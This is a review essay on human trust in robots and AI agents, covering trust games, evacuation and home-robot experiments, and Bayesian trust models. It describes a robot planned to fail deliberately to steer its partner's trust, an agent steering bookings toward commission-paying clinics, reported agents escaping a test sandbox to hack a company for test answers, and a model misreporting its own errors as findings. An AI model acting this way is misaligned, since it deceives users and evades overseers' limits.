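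The main problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that the effect sizes do not measure how vulnerability affects trust. Each one compares two versions of a robot, or two things that people knew about it. One study compared a robot fitness instructor with a tablet (0.63), another compared a robot's constant gaze with an averted one (−0.55), and a third compared agents with good and bad reputations (0.50). Participants in both conditions of each study were vulnerable in much the same way. The 0.49 therefore measures how much such changes raised trust among people who depended on a robot for a task. It does not show that depending on a robot raises trust. Even if the changes raised trust more among people who depended on a robot than among people who did not, that would not show which group trusted the robot more.

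To measure the effect of vulnerability, an experimenter would keep the robot the same and change what people stand to lose, for example by having the robot carry a mug to some participants and medicine to others. One of the 21 studies varied the risk in a card game, but McKenna and colleagues instead used its comparison between the kinds of information players received.

The categories also overlap. In one study, a robot asked students to let it into their dormitory. McKenna and colleagues list this study under personal information in their text but under large robots in their table. They acknowledge that their sorting was subjective and that raters who did not know the purpose of their study would have done it better. The sorting still gives a useful overview of the field, and it shows that only a handful of usable studies exposed people to a large robot.

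### Sending money to a robot

Money is the easiest of the five losses to study in a laboratory, because the experimenter can set the stakes exactly and nobody gets hurt. The standard method is the trust game, also called the investment game, which the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. *Trust and Partner Selection in Social Networks* (2010) describes a version in which two players start with the same sum. The investor sends any part of hers to the trustee, and the experimenter triples what she sends. The trustee then decides how much to return.

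Suppose both start with 10 coins and the investor sends 6. She keeps 4, the trustee receives 18, and he now has 28. If he returns 9, she finishes with 13 and he finishes with 19, so both have gained. If he returns nothing, she finishes with 4 and he keeps all 28. If she had sent nothing, both would still have 10. In general, when both start with *e*, the investor sends *I* and the trustee returns *R*, they finish with:

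- Investor: *e* − *I* + *R*
- Trustee: *e* + 3*I* − *R*

Every coin the investor sends adds two coins to the pair's combined wealth, but she gains only if the trustee returns more than a third of what he received. In a single round, a trustee who cares only about money will return nothing, and an investor who foresees this will send nothing. However, *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017), which uses a ten-round version, reports that people typically invest and return substantial amounts.

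People seem to be about as willing to invest in a robot as in a person. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2019), in *Trust in humans and robots*, compared nearly identical games with human and robot trustees. They programmed the robots to copy choices that human trustees had made earlier in the same situations, so a robot was as likely as a person to return a fair share. People invested similar amounts in both, but their social emotions differed, depending partly on whether the outcome affected another person. People can therefore invest equally in a robot and a person while having different attitudes to them.

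Wu, Valdesolo and Boerkoel (2016) used a coin entrustment game. In the version that *The Emotional Dilemma* (2023) describes, a person and a robot secretly entrust between one and ten coins to each other. Each then decides whether to return the other's coins, and the owner receives double for any returned. The number of coins entrusted indicates trust, while returning them indicates cooperation. Wu and colleagues found that people cooperated with humans and robots at similar rates but came to trust the robots more completely.

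People also change the amount they send for reasons unrelated to how the robot behaves. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, had 32 people play with a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Each player met eight faces, which differed in eye size, eye shape and eyebrow thickness. Players sent significantly more to faces with round eyes than to those with narrow eyes, and their questionnaire ratings showed the same preference. Barrow and Moore never told players what any robot returned, so that one robot's response would not influence the next investment. The players therefore had only the face to judge by, and it gave them no information about the program that controlled whether the robot sent money back.

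A transfer has an advantage over a questionnaire because the investor gives up something she could have kept. How much she gives up depends on what the study pays. Barrow and Moore offered their participants a chance to win one of two £25 vouchers, which is a modest stake.

The investor's motives are harder to infer from a transfer. She may send 6 coins because she expects a return, enjoys gambling or is generous. Generosity makes less sense when the trustee is a robot with no use for money. But she may then suspect that the coins go back to the experimenter, in which case her loss harms nobody and isn't the result of anyone's greed. Two extra rounds would help to separate these motives. In one, she could bet on a lottery with the same odds, which would show her willingness to take risks. In the other, the robot could return nothing, so that anything she sent would be a gift.

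A transfer is also a poor measure of how competent people think the robot is, because returning coins takes almost no skill. It may not measure their beliefs about the robot's intentions either, because an investor may have no view of what the robot is trying to do and simply assume that the programmers made it return about half. If she treats the robot as a device with fixed odds, she is closer to a farmer gambling on the rain than to someone who trusts another party, as Mayer and colleagues understand trust.

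### Following a robot through smoke

Researchers cannot put participants in real physical danger, so they stage it. The best-known attempt is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, which Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech published in 2016. Each participant first followed a robot to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot guided badly, for example by taking a roundabout route. Then artificial smoke filled the hallway, a fire alarm went off, and the robot pointed towards an exit the participant did not know. All 26 participants followed its directions, including those who had just seen it guide badly. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), that the team had expected some people to trust the robot, but not all. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out,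 and most people still did not leave by the door they had come in by.

The participants' opinions of the robot did not predict whether they followed it. As Lewis and colleagues point out, even those who rated it a poor guide did so. In earlier simulated evacuations by the same researchers, people rated an unreliable robot as less trustworthy and were less inclined to follow it.

The study's title calls this behaviour overtrust, but there are other explanations. Some participants may not have believed the fire was real, and others may not have realised they had a choice. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022) report in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* that only a third of Robinette's participants noticed the doorway they had come in through. A person who sees smoke, a robot and only one way out can follow the robot without thinking well of it.

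Washburn and colleagues studied this second explanation in a university library, where students followed a delivery robot to three stops. At one stop the robot halted beside an emergency exit, although the package belonged in an office a few feet away. About half of the participants noticed the exit when the robot communicated only by sounds, but none did when it also spoke. The version with speech included only four individuals and two pairs of friends, but the result suggests that an engaging robot can draw attention away from alternatives. If so, people may follow such a robot without weighing the risk.

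On another route, the robot stopped in front of a door with a sign warning that it was an emergency exit and that an alarm would sound. Nobody opened it, even when the robot waited for a minute. Washburn and colleagues say that the students did not overtrust the robot, but they were also unsure what it needed, since it could only beep. When it nudged the door, all three people who saw this thought it had broken down. We therefore cannot conclude from the experiment whether the students would have refused a clear request.

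Later evacuation experiments have mostly confirmed the original result. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during what participants thought was a different experiment, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. Across various conditions, 95 per cent of the 112 participants followed the robot. A robot may have less influence in a busy building, however, where people may follow the crowd instead. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which participants could follow either a robot or a crowd running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd.

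### A friend's letters and a friend's plant

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) studied the risks of trusting a robot in a home. They invited 40 people, one at a time, to a house at the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and the friend's robot received them. For some participants, it moved smoothly and did what they selected. For the others, it sometimes went the wrong way or carried out the wrong command. The robot then made four odd requests: to throw away a pile of unopened letters, to pour orange juice into a plant, to pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and to log in with a password the robot supplied.

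Participants who met the faulty robot rated it significantly less reliable and trustworthy, but they were about as likely as the others to do what it asked. Washburn and colleagues report that 27 of the 40 poured the juice. People's willingness varied between requests, depending on whether the effects could be undone.

In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem and colleagues sorted the reasons participants gave. Twenty-six of the 40 (65 per cent) described following instructions without question, as if on autopilot. Eight (20 per cent) mentioned the experiment or said they would not normally behave like this, and six (15 per cent) expressed regret. More participants may have had the experiment in mind, because nobody asked them about it directly. Washburn and colleagues suggest that volunteering makes people more compliant, since someone who has agreed to a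 small request is more likely to agree to a larger one.

It is unclear how vulnerable these participants were. The letters, the plant and the laptop belonged to somebody else, so the participants risked little more than embarrassment or the anger of a fictional friend. If trust is willingness to be vulnerable, pouring the juice is weak evidence of trust, though it may show obedience. The ratings may not have matched the behaviour because the ratings measured what people thought of the robot, while the behaviour measured how far they would go along with an experiment.

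Salem and colleagues recognise much of this difficulty. An ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment with a serious hazard, and even if one did, participants might feel safe because they know a university is responsible for them. The participants who saw smoke in Robinette's hallway may have felt safe for the same reason. Salem and colleagues recommend longer studies in people's own homes, where a spoiled plant or a lost letter would belong to the participant.

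### Robots that admit their mistakes

Some researchers have reversed the roles and made the robot seem vulnerable. Hannibal and Weiss describe several such experiments. In a 2016 experiment by Nikolas Martelaro and colleagues, a simple robot taught people to build a circuit with LED lights. When the robot expressed vulnerability, people reported more trust in it and a stronger sense of companionship. In 2018, Sarah Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues had a robot play a railway-building game with groups of people. The players engaged with the robot much more when it made vulnerable comments instead of neutral ones. Margaret Traeger and colleagues later found that such comments also improved communication among the human players.

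McKenna and colleagues calculate fairly large effects, with a g of 0.64 for Martelaro's robot and 0.81 for Sebo's. They include both in their analysis of the user's vulnerability, although the experiments varied how vulnerable the robot seemed. Sebo's result is one of the largest in the task category, so part of that category's 0.49 comes from what a robot said about itself.

Admitting weakness does not always help. Hannibal and Weiss also describe a navigation task in which people found a robot less trustworthy when it blamed itself for errors. In a repair task they describe, people liked a robot more when it disclosed feelings, but they also felt less in control of their data. One possible explanation is that an admission suggests the robot is honest but also shows that it makes mistakes, which may matter more when the task depends heavily on the robot's skill. Whether an admission also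 creates an emotional bond is a question about trust in the robot's intentions.

None of these robots had anything to lose. A person who admits a mistake risks ridicule or dismissal, and we find the admission touching partly because of that risk. A robot that plays a recorded apology takes no such risk. Hannibal and Weiss make the related criticism that researchers have reduced vulnerability to a few sentences that imitate human weakness. In their view, vulnerability depends on the situation and on how the interaction unfolds, and robots have weaknesses of their own.

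To identify these weaknesses, they interviewed eight robotics experts and drew up 13 categories in four groups: the robot's body, its processing of information, the people around it and its setting. A robot can wear out, learn the wrong thing, get kicked by people or get stuck in a narrow corridor. Some of the experts disliked the word "vulnerability". Alan Wagner, who worked on the evacuation study, thought it didn't suit robots because it suggests that they have a will of their own. Birgit Graf, another expert, preferred to speak of situations in which a robot could run into problems. Her wording is clearer, because the owner bears the loss when someone kicks a delivery robot down the stairs.

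### Is vulnerability always too much exposure?

Hannibal and Weiss also argue that trust presupposes vulnerability. Someone who could not be harmed or disappointed would have no need to trust anyone, so a designer who tried to increase trust by removing all of the user's vulnerability would remove the need for trust. Hannibal and Weiss therefore object to how researchers think about vulnerability. Engineers tend to regard it as a fault that better technology should remove, while critics such as Turkle regard it as an opening for exploitation, and both treat it as overexposure.

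They illustrate this with *Rest Energy*, a 1980 performance by the artists Marina Abramović and Ulay. The two leaned back and held a drawn bow between them for about four minutes, with the arrow pointing at Abramović's heart. She later called it the ultimate portrait of trust. A rubber-tipped arrow would have required little trust because it would have put her in little danger.

The argument succeeds as a point about the concept of trust, but it doesn't show that designers should leave people exposed. A stop button makes a hospital robot safer partly because the patient doesn't have to trust it as much, and she probably loses nothing by trusting it less. Vulnerability is worth accepting for what people get in return. The man who tells his robot about his heart condition gets reminders that suit it, and someone learning a skill from a robot has to let it see her mistakes. In such cases, a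 designer couldn't remove the exposure without removing the benefit. But a worker gains nothing from having a heavy robot arm swing close to his head, because the same arm would be just as useful to him behind a screen.

In her dissertation, *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation*, Hannibal (2022) studied vulnerability in an everyday setting. Participants in an online survey went through scenarios in which a robot helped them shop for clothes and committed a small breach of trust over money, privacy or openness. They felt vulnerable, and how vulnerable they felt correlated with how trustworthy they rated the robot. The purchases were imaginary, so participants had nothing real to lose, but the result suggests that a trust experiment can make people feel vulnerable without staging an emergency such as a fire.

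Hannibal then repeated the privacy scenario and added interviews. This time, how vulnerable people felt was only slightly related to whether they would consider dealing with the robot again. Those who trusted it despite the breach said they expected it to be useful or entertaining.

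## Trust in an agent's competence

A robot is useful only if it is competent, and most research on trust in machines asks whether people believe that it is.

An agent's competence depends on the task. A household robot may fold shirts perfectly and be unable to iron them. Which of two AI models is more competent can also depend on the task. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models using indexes from the research group Epoch AI, each of which combines the results of many tests. Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

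Within a domain, an agent is capable of a task if it can do it at all, and reliable if it does it consistently. One success proves capability, but establishing reliability takes many trials. A robot that fails one time in four still has about a 1 in 18 chance of completing ten tasks without a mistake, so a flawless demonstration of ten tasks does not prove that a robot is reliable.

An AI agent can be capable of a task but far from reliable at it. For example, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra, playing the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, won 98 per cent of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17 per cent at the hardest.

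How much reliability a person needs from an agent depends on whether she can check the result. A programmer with good automatic tests can use an agent that succeeds one time in five, because she can throw away the failures and run it again. A patient who takes whatever pills a robot brings him has no such test, so a robot that can bring the right pills is of little use to him unless it does so reliably.

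### Performance in the control room

Lee and See count an automatic system's past record as part of its "performance", and they judge performance by how well the system meets the operator's goals. A pump controller that holds the flow steady performs well for an operator who wants an even product but badly for one who wants to finish the batch early.

The founding experiments on this kind of trust date from the late 1980s and the 1990s. Muir, Moray and Lee introduced faults into simulated process plants, such as a pasteurisation plant, and asked the operators to rate their trust as they worked.

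Trust fell after a fault and recovered after the repair, but neither change was instantaneous. Lee and Moray found that a simple equation described this pattern, in which a fault's effect is largest at first and then shrinks. Suppose that a fault lowers trust in a controller by 20 points and that each later trial without a fault restores a quarter of the remaining loss. Trust is then 15 points below its original level after one trial, about 11 after two and about 8 after three. Their time-series model accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation.

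A fault in one controller did not lower the operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large one that produced a constant error, presumably because operators can learn to correct for a constant error.

Muir and Moray found that operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with faith in it, and only later judged its dependability and predictability. Muir had predicted the reverse order, with predictability first, then dependability, and faith last. Lee and See explain the result by suggesting that people use whatever information they have. On the first day, the operators had a description of the automation's purpose but no record of its performance.

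Lee and Moray's finding about self-confidence means that an operator who trusts a controller more than another operator does may still use it less. For example, an operator who rates her trust in the controller at 70 out of 100 and her own skill at 80 would work the pump by hand. Another who rates his trust at only 50 and his own skill at 40 would switch the controller on. In a later experiment by Victor Riley, students had more confidence in themselves than airline pilots did, and they handed fewer tasks to the automation. Unlike the students, the pilots were used to automation.

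These results help explain why opinions of the same machine can diverge widely. An operator cannot see how well an automatic pump controller works unless she uses it. If she trusts it slightly too little to switch it on, she learns nothing more about it. A colleague who trusts it slightly more switches it on, sees it work and comes to trust it further. Lee and See suggest that this is also why trust does not fully recover when a controller improves, since operators who have gone back to manual control do not see the improvement. The problem is less severe with a device that only gives information, such as one that marks possible targets on a screen, because people can watch it without depending on it.

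Researchers have looked for a level of reliability below which trust collapses, but their estimates range from 60 to 90 per cent. Lee and See conclude that there is no single threshold. The timing of failures also matters. If a system is unreliable at first and then improves, people trust it less than its later performance would justify.

### How much the robot's performance matters

In a 2011 meta-analysis, Peter Hancock and colleagues tried to compare performance with everything else that might affect trust in a robot. They grouped the influences into factors related to the robot, the task and environment, and the person. The average correlation with trust was 0.26 across ten correlational studies, and the average effect across eleven experiments was 0.71 standard deviations. According to the summary in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021), robot factors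 had the largest effect, followed by task factors and then personal factors.

This is good evidence that a robot's conduct affects how far people trust it, but the ranking shows less about competence, for two reasons. First, the robot's group of factors includes its appearance and personality as well as its performance. Second, the size of an effect depends on how much the experimenter varies the cause. An experimenter can easily make a robot fail half the time, but the participants are often much alike. In two of the experiments described below, their average age was 24. Differences between people might look more important in a study that included nervous pensioners and experienced factory workers. Hancock and colleagues updated their analysis with more research in 2021 and found significant predictors of trust in all three groups, including the human one.

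### Trust as a running count

To adjust to its user's trust, a robot needs an estimate of that trust. Giving the user a questionnaire every few minutes is impractical, so engineers have tried to calculate trust from what the user has seen the robot do.

The simplest calculation is a count of successes and failures. Suppose a woman has a new robot and no idea how often it will succeed. A Beta distribution can represent her uncertainty as a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, determine the curve's shape, and its mean is α / (α + β). When α and β are both 1, the curve is flat, which means she considers every success rate equally likely, and the mean is 0.5. Each success then adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β. If the robot's true success rate is constant and its tasks are independent, these updates follow Bayes' rule exactly.

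Eight successes and two failures turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(9, 3). If we measure her trust by the mean, it is 9/12 = 0.75. This is a little below the robot's record of 0.8 because the starting values work like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

Most people react more strongly to failures than to successes. A modeller can allow for this by adding 2 to β for every failure. The same ten tasks then give Beta(9, 5), and trust is 9/14 = 0.64.

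The model reproduces the way trust stabilizes with experience. If each outcome counts once, a failure at the robot's first task lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.33, while a failure after 80 successes and 20 failures lowers it only from 0.794 to 0.786. A narrower curve means the woman holds her opinion more firmly. Beta(9, 3) and Beta(90, 30) both have a mean of 0.75, but the second is about a third as wide.

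Because the woman counts each failure double, her trust in a robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time will approach 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2) = 0.67 rather than 0.8. If her trust is an estimate of the robot's success rate, she will undertrust the robot however long she uses it. But her trust may also reflect how much the failures matter to her. In that case it mixes her belief about the robot's competence with the stakes, which were separate in the example of the mug and the medicine.

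The model fits less well with what Lee and See report about first impressions. Real users seem to keep holding a bad start against a machine, but in the model the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final result. A robot that fails only its first two tasks and one that fails only its last two both end at 0.75 after ten tasks, although the first rose from 0.25 and the second fell from 0.9.

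### Fitting the count to a person

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) estimated how heavily each person weighs success and failure. Their model describes a person by four numbers: the starting values of α and β, the amount *w*ˢ that a success adds to α, and the amount *w*ᶠ that a failure adds to β. The mean of the resulting distribution predicts the trust score the person will report.

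Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people from an earlier experiment, who had steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. An automatic detector that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable helped them. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang started from the values that fitted the other 38, adjusted them to the person's first ten ratings, then gave the model only every tenth rating.

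Guo and Yang's model had an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a model by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek. The comparison slightly disadvantages OPTIMo, which normally also takes account of when the user intervenes. Guo and Yang removed that information so that all three models would use only the detector's record. Their own model was more accurate when it received ratings more often, with an error of 0.059 when it received every second rating and 0.085 when it received only every twenty-fifth.

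For most participants *w*ᶠ was larger than *w*ˢ, so failures did count for more. But the pattern of trust also varied, and Guo and Yang sorted participants into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the detector's record and settled down, "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers", whose trust was low throughout. Four participants reported almost no trust whatever the detector did. The labels don't prove that most people reason in a Bayesian way, because the sorting relied partly on how well the model predicted each person. Still, the disbelievers are a problem for any theory in which trust in competence depends only on performance.

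*TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams, where people also hear about a robot from one another. When a teammate reports how much she trusts a robot, the listener compares her figure with his own and revises his, even if he has not seen the robot at work. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully.

### From one task to another

A single count of an agent's successes does not distinguish between tasks. This is reasonable for a threat detector, which does only one thing, but a household robot that has fetched eighty mugs has not shown that it can bath a baby.

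Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how far trust in a robot's competence carries over from one task to another. Their 32 participants watched a real robot pick up objects and find its way around a mock studio apartment, and watched a self-driving car in virtual reality as it parked and negotiated junctions. They first sorted the tasks into easy and difficult ones. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their trust that the robot would succeed at three tasks, watched it either succeed or fail at two others, and rated the three again.

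Trust carried over mainly to similar tasks. In the household experiment, people's trust ratings for the task they had watched differed on average by 0.28 points from their ratings for a task in the same category, but by 1.78 points from their ratings for a task in the other category. Success also carried over more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving experiment, after people saw the car succeed at a task, their ratings for easier tasks differed from their rating for that task by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for harder tasks. This is sensible, since a car that can merge into heavy traffic can probably merge on an empty road. After a failure, distrust seemed to spread more to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant.

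Soh and colleagues also had participants fill in Muir's general questionnaire, rating how far they could count on the robot and how much they trusted it overall. These ratings correlated at more than 0.9 with trust in the robot to do tasks of the same category and difficulty as those they had watched, but at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in it to do tasks of a different category. When people say how much they trust "the robot", they are therefore mostly reporting how much they trust it to do tasks like those they have just seen.

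To model this, Soh and colleagues replaced the single number with a function that gives a level of trust for every task. They represent each task as a point in an abstract space, with similar tasks close together. In one version, a Gaussian process, watching the robot do one task changes trust in another by an amount that depends on the distance between them. The similarity of two tasks is e^(−*d*), where *d* is a squared distance in this space. Nearly all of the change in trust carries over at *d* = 0.1, where the similarity is 0.90, but hardly any does at *d* = 3, where it is 0.05. A second version uses a neural network to learn from data how people update their trust, and a third combines the two.

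Soh and colleagues tested the models on participants whose data they had held back. For household tasks, the combined model's predictions were off by an average of 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.182 for a model with a single level of trust and 0.249 for a model in which trust never changes. The improvement over a single level is modest, perhaps because each person saw only two demonstrations. Removing the Bayesian part of the combined model made its predictions worse, but the neural part often made large corrections to the Bayesian part, so people's trust does not follow Bayes' rule exactly.

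The models measure distance between tasks by comparing the words that describe them, which can produce serious errors. Given a robot that had avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, one model sensibly predicted that people would trust it at 0.86 to go to the table and at 0.61 to pick up a banana, but also at 0.83 to "Navigate to the moon". No participant would have made that mistake, because people know that the moon is far away. But people also have to judge how similar tasks are, and with an unfamiliar kind of agent they may have little knowledge on which to base that judgment.

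### Agents with uneven competence

AI agents are hard to judge in this way because their competence does not vary across tasks as people would expect. A new colleague who writes excellent code and analyses data well can probably also plan a small experiment. Epoch AI tested whether something similar is true of AI models by giving six of them 11 tasks from its own work, with roughly the information a new employee would get. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better at well-defined work such as coding than at work that called for judgement.

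Some of the gaps in competence were between tasks that sound almost the same. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now leaves part of this work to it. But when asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, it produced a cluttered one with too much information. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these blanks as a finding about the models' abilities. A manager who had seen only its code would have had little reason to expect this mistake.

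General test scores are not a safe guide to competence either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of capabilities.

The tests cover one employer's tasks, and in the October round each model had only one attempt at each, so they show more about capability than reliability. But they suggest that a person who delegates to an AI agent should keep something like a separate record of the agent's performance on each kind of task, and start a new one when the task changes, even if the new task has a similar name.

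### A robot that plans around trust

A robot can also use an estimate of the user's trust to decide what to do next. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot arm that works with a human partner to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for something, the partner can let it continue or step in and move the object herself. The pair scores points depending on the result. The last column of the table below, calculated from these points, gives the chance of success at which letting the robot try is worth as much as stepping in.

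| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Partner steps in | Break-even chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 0.75 |

In the model, the partner's trust determines how likely she thinks the robot is to succeed. This belief and the points determine how likely she is to let it continue. If she thinks the robot has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding with the glass, she lets it continue only about 5 per cent of the time. At 75 per cent she lets it continue half the time, and at 90 per cent about 86 per cent of the time. She loses no points if the robot fails with a bottle, so she will usually let it try even if she distrusts it.

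The robot cannot observe trust directly. It assigns a probability to each of seven levels of trust and revises these probabilities as it sees whether its partner steps in and whether its own attempts succeed. It then chooses the sequence of actions with the highest expected score for the whole task. Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. To estimate how trust changes and how it affects people's choices, Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people who worked through the task online with videos of the robot.

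They then compared this robot with one that ignored trust, in experiments with 201 people online and 20 in the laboratory. Both robots always succeeded if their partner let them. The robot that ignored trust started with the wine glass, because it was worth the most, and people often stopped it. The robot that considered trust started with the bottles and left the glass until last. With this robot, people online stepped in 31 per cent less often over the glass and 54 per cent less often over the can. In the laboratory, they stepped in 71 per cent less often over the glass and never over the can. Teams with this robot scored significantly more points in both experiments.

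Average trust, however, developed in much the same way in both groups. The robot that planned around trust had an advantage because it attempted the risky object only after its partner had seen it succeed. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies the same approach to a robot that plans its route through a shared workspace, where a person with low trust may take over.

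Too much trust can hurt a team's performance. Chen and colleagues also worked out what a robot should do if it would drop the glass nine times in ten. Its partner should step in, but she won't if she trusts the robot too much. In the best plan, the robot first reached for the can to test her trust. If she let it continue, the robot inferred that her trust was high and failed with the bottles on purpose, so that she would step in when it reached for the glass. This plan was not tested on people, but in 10,000 simulated runs of each plan it scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust.

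The plan works only because the model has a single level of trust, so dropping a bottle lowers trust with the glass by the same amount as trust with everything else. Evidence from Soh and colleagues suggests that the loss of trust would carry over between such similar tasks, though perhaps not completely. A bigger problem is that the robot corrects its partner's false belief about the glass by making the partner wrongly think it is clumsy with bottles. Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them and will judge it mainly by its ability. A partner who found out that the robot dropped the bottles on purpose would have good reason to stop judging it that way. Chen and colleagues chose failure as the signal because their robot arm could not speak. A robot that can speak could correct the belief honestly by warning its partner about the glass.

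### What a success rate leaves out

All of these models learn from the agent's past performance, which is a poor guide if the agent changes. Guo and Yang, like Chen and colleagues, assume that the robot's ability stays constant. But a robot wears out, and a company can replace the model behind a software agent overnight. Suppose an update completely breaks an agent that has 80 successes and 20 failures. In the simple Beta model, it would have to fail 60 times in a row before trust fell to 0.5, or 20 times if failures count double. This stability makes the model realistic in ordinary use, but the same stability may have kept the officers of the Royal Majesty from doubting a GPS receiver that had worked well for three and a half years. A modeller can give old evidence less weight, but then the estimate becomes less steady when the agent hasn't changed.

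A count also depends on what the person records as a success. Suppose a man's software agent has booked 50 medical appointments for him without a mistake, so his trust in it stands at 51/52, or 0.98. He doesn't know that it favours clinics that pay its maker a commission, and that he could often have seen a doctor sooner and closer to home. If he found out, he could reclassify those bookings as failures, but they would be unusual failures, because the agent did what it was trying to do.

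Making the agent more competent would not help him either. A less competent agent might occasionally book the wrong clinic, which would give him a reason to look into how it chooses, but he would never think to question a better agent's bookings. If he let his current agent make another 50 bookings, his trust in it would rise to 0.99. Soh and colleagues, who deliberately studied only robots that do not set out to deceive, acknowledge that trust in a robot's intentions also needs study, and that trust in competence and trust in intentions both matter most in new and uncertain situations.

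## Trust in an agent's intentions

The man's booking agent is good at booking appointments, but he has misjudged what it is trying to do and for whom. Researchers describe such mistakes as being about an agent's "intentions" or "motives", but they use these words for four different things: its benevolence towards its user, its integrity, the goal it actually pursues, and the purpose its makers gave it.

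### Benevolence, integrity, goal and purpose

Mayer and colleagues call a trustee benevolent if it wants to do good to the trustor for reasons other than its own profit and has some attachment to that particular person. They avoid the broader word "intentions" because a trustee's intentions may have little to do with the trustor, as when a salesman only wants to make money. The booking agent would be benevolent if it wanted this man to see a good doctor soon.

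Integrity depends partly on whether the trustor accepts the trustee's principles. A company that pursues profit at all costs follows a principle, but few of its customers would say it has integrity. An agent could have integrity without caring about its users, for example if it told every user which clinics paid commission.

An agent's goal is what its choices aim at, such as earning commission. Its purpose is the reason its makers built it. Lee and See treat a machine's purpose as the counterpart of benevolence in a person. They reason that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, so operators who know what a controller is for will tend to trust it to do that job.

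This works well for a pump controller, because its designers want what the operator wants. But the booking agent's makers may have built it to earn commissions, in which case it serves the man badly even though it does exactly what it was built to do. An agent can also pursue a goal that its makers never intended. According to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that was meant to measure skill.

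Lee and See also describe benevolence as an alignment between the trustee's motives and the trustor's, which leaves out attachment. Suppose the booking agent's maker earned a fee for every day it cut from the man's waiting time. The agent's goal would be aligned with his, but we wouldn't say it was fond of him. Mayer and colleagues think that matching interests can produce cooperation without trust, because the trustor has little to fear. Alignment is easier to apply to machines than benevolence is, since we can compare an agent's goal with a user's without deciding whether the agent can care about the user. But alignment protects the man only while the interests match. If the fee ended, he would have no reason to expect the agent to keep looking for early appointments.

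### Choosing a mentor

Mayer and colleagues use the example of an employee and a possible mentor to show that ability, integrity and benevolence can vary independently. An able mentor knows the profession, the company and its politics, but this shows only that he could help her. If he is also known for dealing honourably, she can credit him with integrity. She may still hesitate to tell him about her mistakes, because an honest manager with no attachment to her may use the information however it best helps the company, even at her expense. A benevolent manager might try to protect her, but if he lacked ability, he might not know who in the company should hear what, and he could seriously damage her career.

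Mayer and colleagues find another case harder to decide. An able manager treats other people badly but is attached to one employee, and keeps giving her resources at their expense. She has good evidence of his benevolence toward her, yet she may wonder when he will betray her too. They think whether she trusts him depends partly on her general propensity to trust. The case suggests why people look for integrity even in someone who is kind to them. His benevolence depends on an attachment that may fade, but a principled manager would treat her fairly without one.

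An AI assistant supplied by a company may give an employee excellent help with work she finds difficult and also report her difficulties to her manager, because the company set it up to do so. It has not necessarily lied to her or broken any rule. To decide what to tell it, she needs to know whose interests it serves, which she cannot infer from its skill or honesty.

### Can do and will do

Castelfranchi and Falcone's model of trust combines the "can do" and "will do" beliefs with the trustor's dependence on the trustee (Ning, 2025, *Understanding The Development of Human Trust in Social Robots*).

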